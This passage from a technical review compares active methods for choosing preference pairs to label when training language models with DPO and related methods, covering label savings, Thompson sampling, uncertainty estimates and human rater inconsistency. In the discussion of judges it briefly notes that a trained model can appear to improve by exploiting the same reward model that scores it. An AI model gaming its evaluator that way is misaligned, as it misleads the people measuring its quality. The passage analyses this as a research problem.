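| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% | 14.2% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 40.5% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 8.8% | 11.5% | 11.7% |

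AERO therefore mostly matched SEA with about a third fewer labels. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the 8-billion-parameter models trained with AERO and online DPO were not clearly better than the starting model or than each other.

AERO also trains on labels from its ensemble, so the comparison with online DPO does not isolate the effect of choosing pairs. Those labels matched the simulated rater's choice 76% of the time. A better control was a version of AERO that sent the same share of prompts to the rater but picked them at random. AERO had a higher average win rate than this control at every number of labels where both had results, so choosing prompts by disagreement helped.

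### Why the results differ

The studies asked different questions under the same heading:

| Study | Source of the answers | Source of the labels | Result compared with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Existing pairs of summaries | Recorded human choices | 33% and 68% fewer labels for equal predictions |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 different language models | A language model | Rules that seek large gaps did better; double Thompson sampling did worse |
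| Oh and colleagues | The model being trained | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain |
| Lin and colleagues | The model being trained | Reward models | Higher average reward in most cases |
| Singhal and colleagues | The model being trained | A reward model | 57% fewer labels and a higher win rate |

Results on Thompson sampling disagree partly because the goals differ. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, double Thompson sampling clearly beat random pairs, but the reward model only had to pick the best of 100 answers from a fixed language model. Comparing the leading answers helps with that task. DPO needs contrasts between good and bad answers, and a reward model for general use must recognize poor answers as well as rank excellent ones.

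The pool of answers limits how much any selection rule can gain over random pairs. Large gaps in quality are hard to find when most pairs are nearly equal, but random pairs miss many of the large gaps when the answers vary widely. This helps explain why reverse double Thompson sampling did so well with 30 language models of very different strength. Nobody has shown that it does equally well with answers from a single model.

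Choosing pairs with a large gap can also fail if the gap is measured with the wrong model. Oh and colleagues' rule used the language model's own implicit reward. DPO training weights each choice in proportion to 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability that the language model already gives to that choice. A choice with a *q* of 0.95 gets only a tenth of the weight of one with a *q* of 0.5. A pair with a large implicit gap is therefore often one that the language model has already learned. Melikidze and colleagues measured the gap with a separate ensemble, which started from a reward model already trained to predict preferences. The ensemble could find clear differences that the language model had yet to learn.

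Methods that estimated the model's uncertainty with an ensemble or gradients mostly did better than those that relied on the language model's own confidence. But an ensemble was not enough, since InfoMax and double Thompson sampling also used one in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. A good uncertainty estimate helps only if the selection rule uses it to find the kind of pair that the training needs.

The results also depend on the judge. Four of the five studies used automatic judges, and in two of them the same reward model supplied the labels and the main measure of success. A selection rule can then look better because it helps the language model exploit that judge. AERO's clear lead under its own reward model shrank on AlpacaEval 2 and disappeared on Arena-Hard. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the active rule won six of the 12 harmlessness comparisons overall but none of the three judged by GPT-5 mini.

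The labelling budget and the baseline also affect the size of a reported saving. ActiveDPO collected 50 labels per round, few enough that each one can change the model noticeably, while random pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback* did well with IPO and SimPO only once the dataset was large. A weak baseline makes any selection rule look good. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving was relative to offline training, whereas Oh and colleagues used a stronger baseline, random pairs with continual updates.

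### Which results used human raters

Of the five studies in the table, only BAL-PM took the labels for its selected comparisons directly from people, who had made their choices years earlier. In *ActiveDPO*, reward models trained on human preferences supplied every label in the experiment. Roy and colleagues' comparison with uniform sampling also used recorded votes.

Real raters are much less consistent than most of these judges. Melo and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60% to 75% between people who label the same pairs. If all raters shared the same probabilities and every pair were equally difficult, the favored answer would win about 72% to 85% of the time, and DPO's net push toward it would be 45% to 71% as strong as with a perfectly consistent judge. If difficulty varied, the push would weaken most for close pairs. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that AERO's judge doesn't reproduce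 this inconsistency, because it always makes the same choice for a given pair.

The cost of labels also varies. Using twenty times as much computing is hard to justify when another model labels pairs almost for free, but it may be worthwhile if a doctor or lawyer has to make each choice.

A test outside language models gives some reason for caution about active selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random selection on 12 simulated control tasks, mostly with artificial labels. When the labels came from a crowd of people instead, no active method beat the same method with random selection. But no version predicted the crowd's choices well, and the paper's method assumes a single annotator, so disagreement between people may have been part of the problem.
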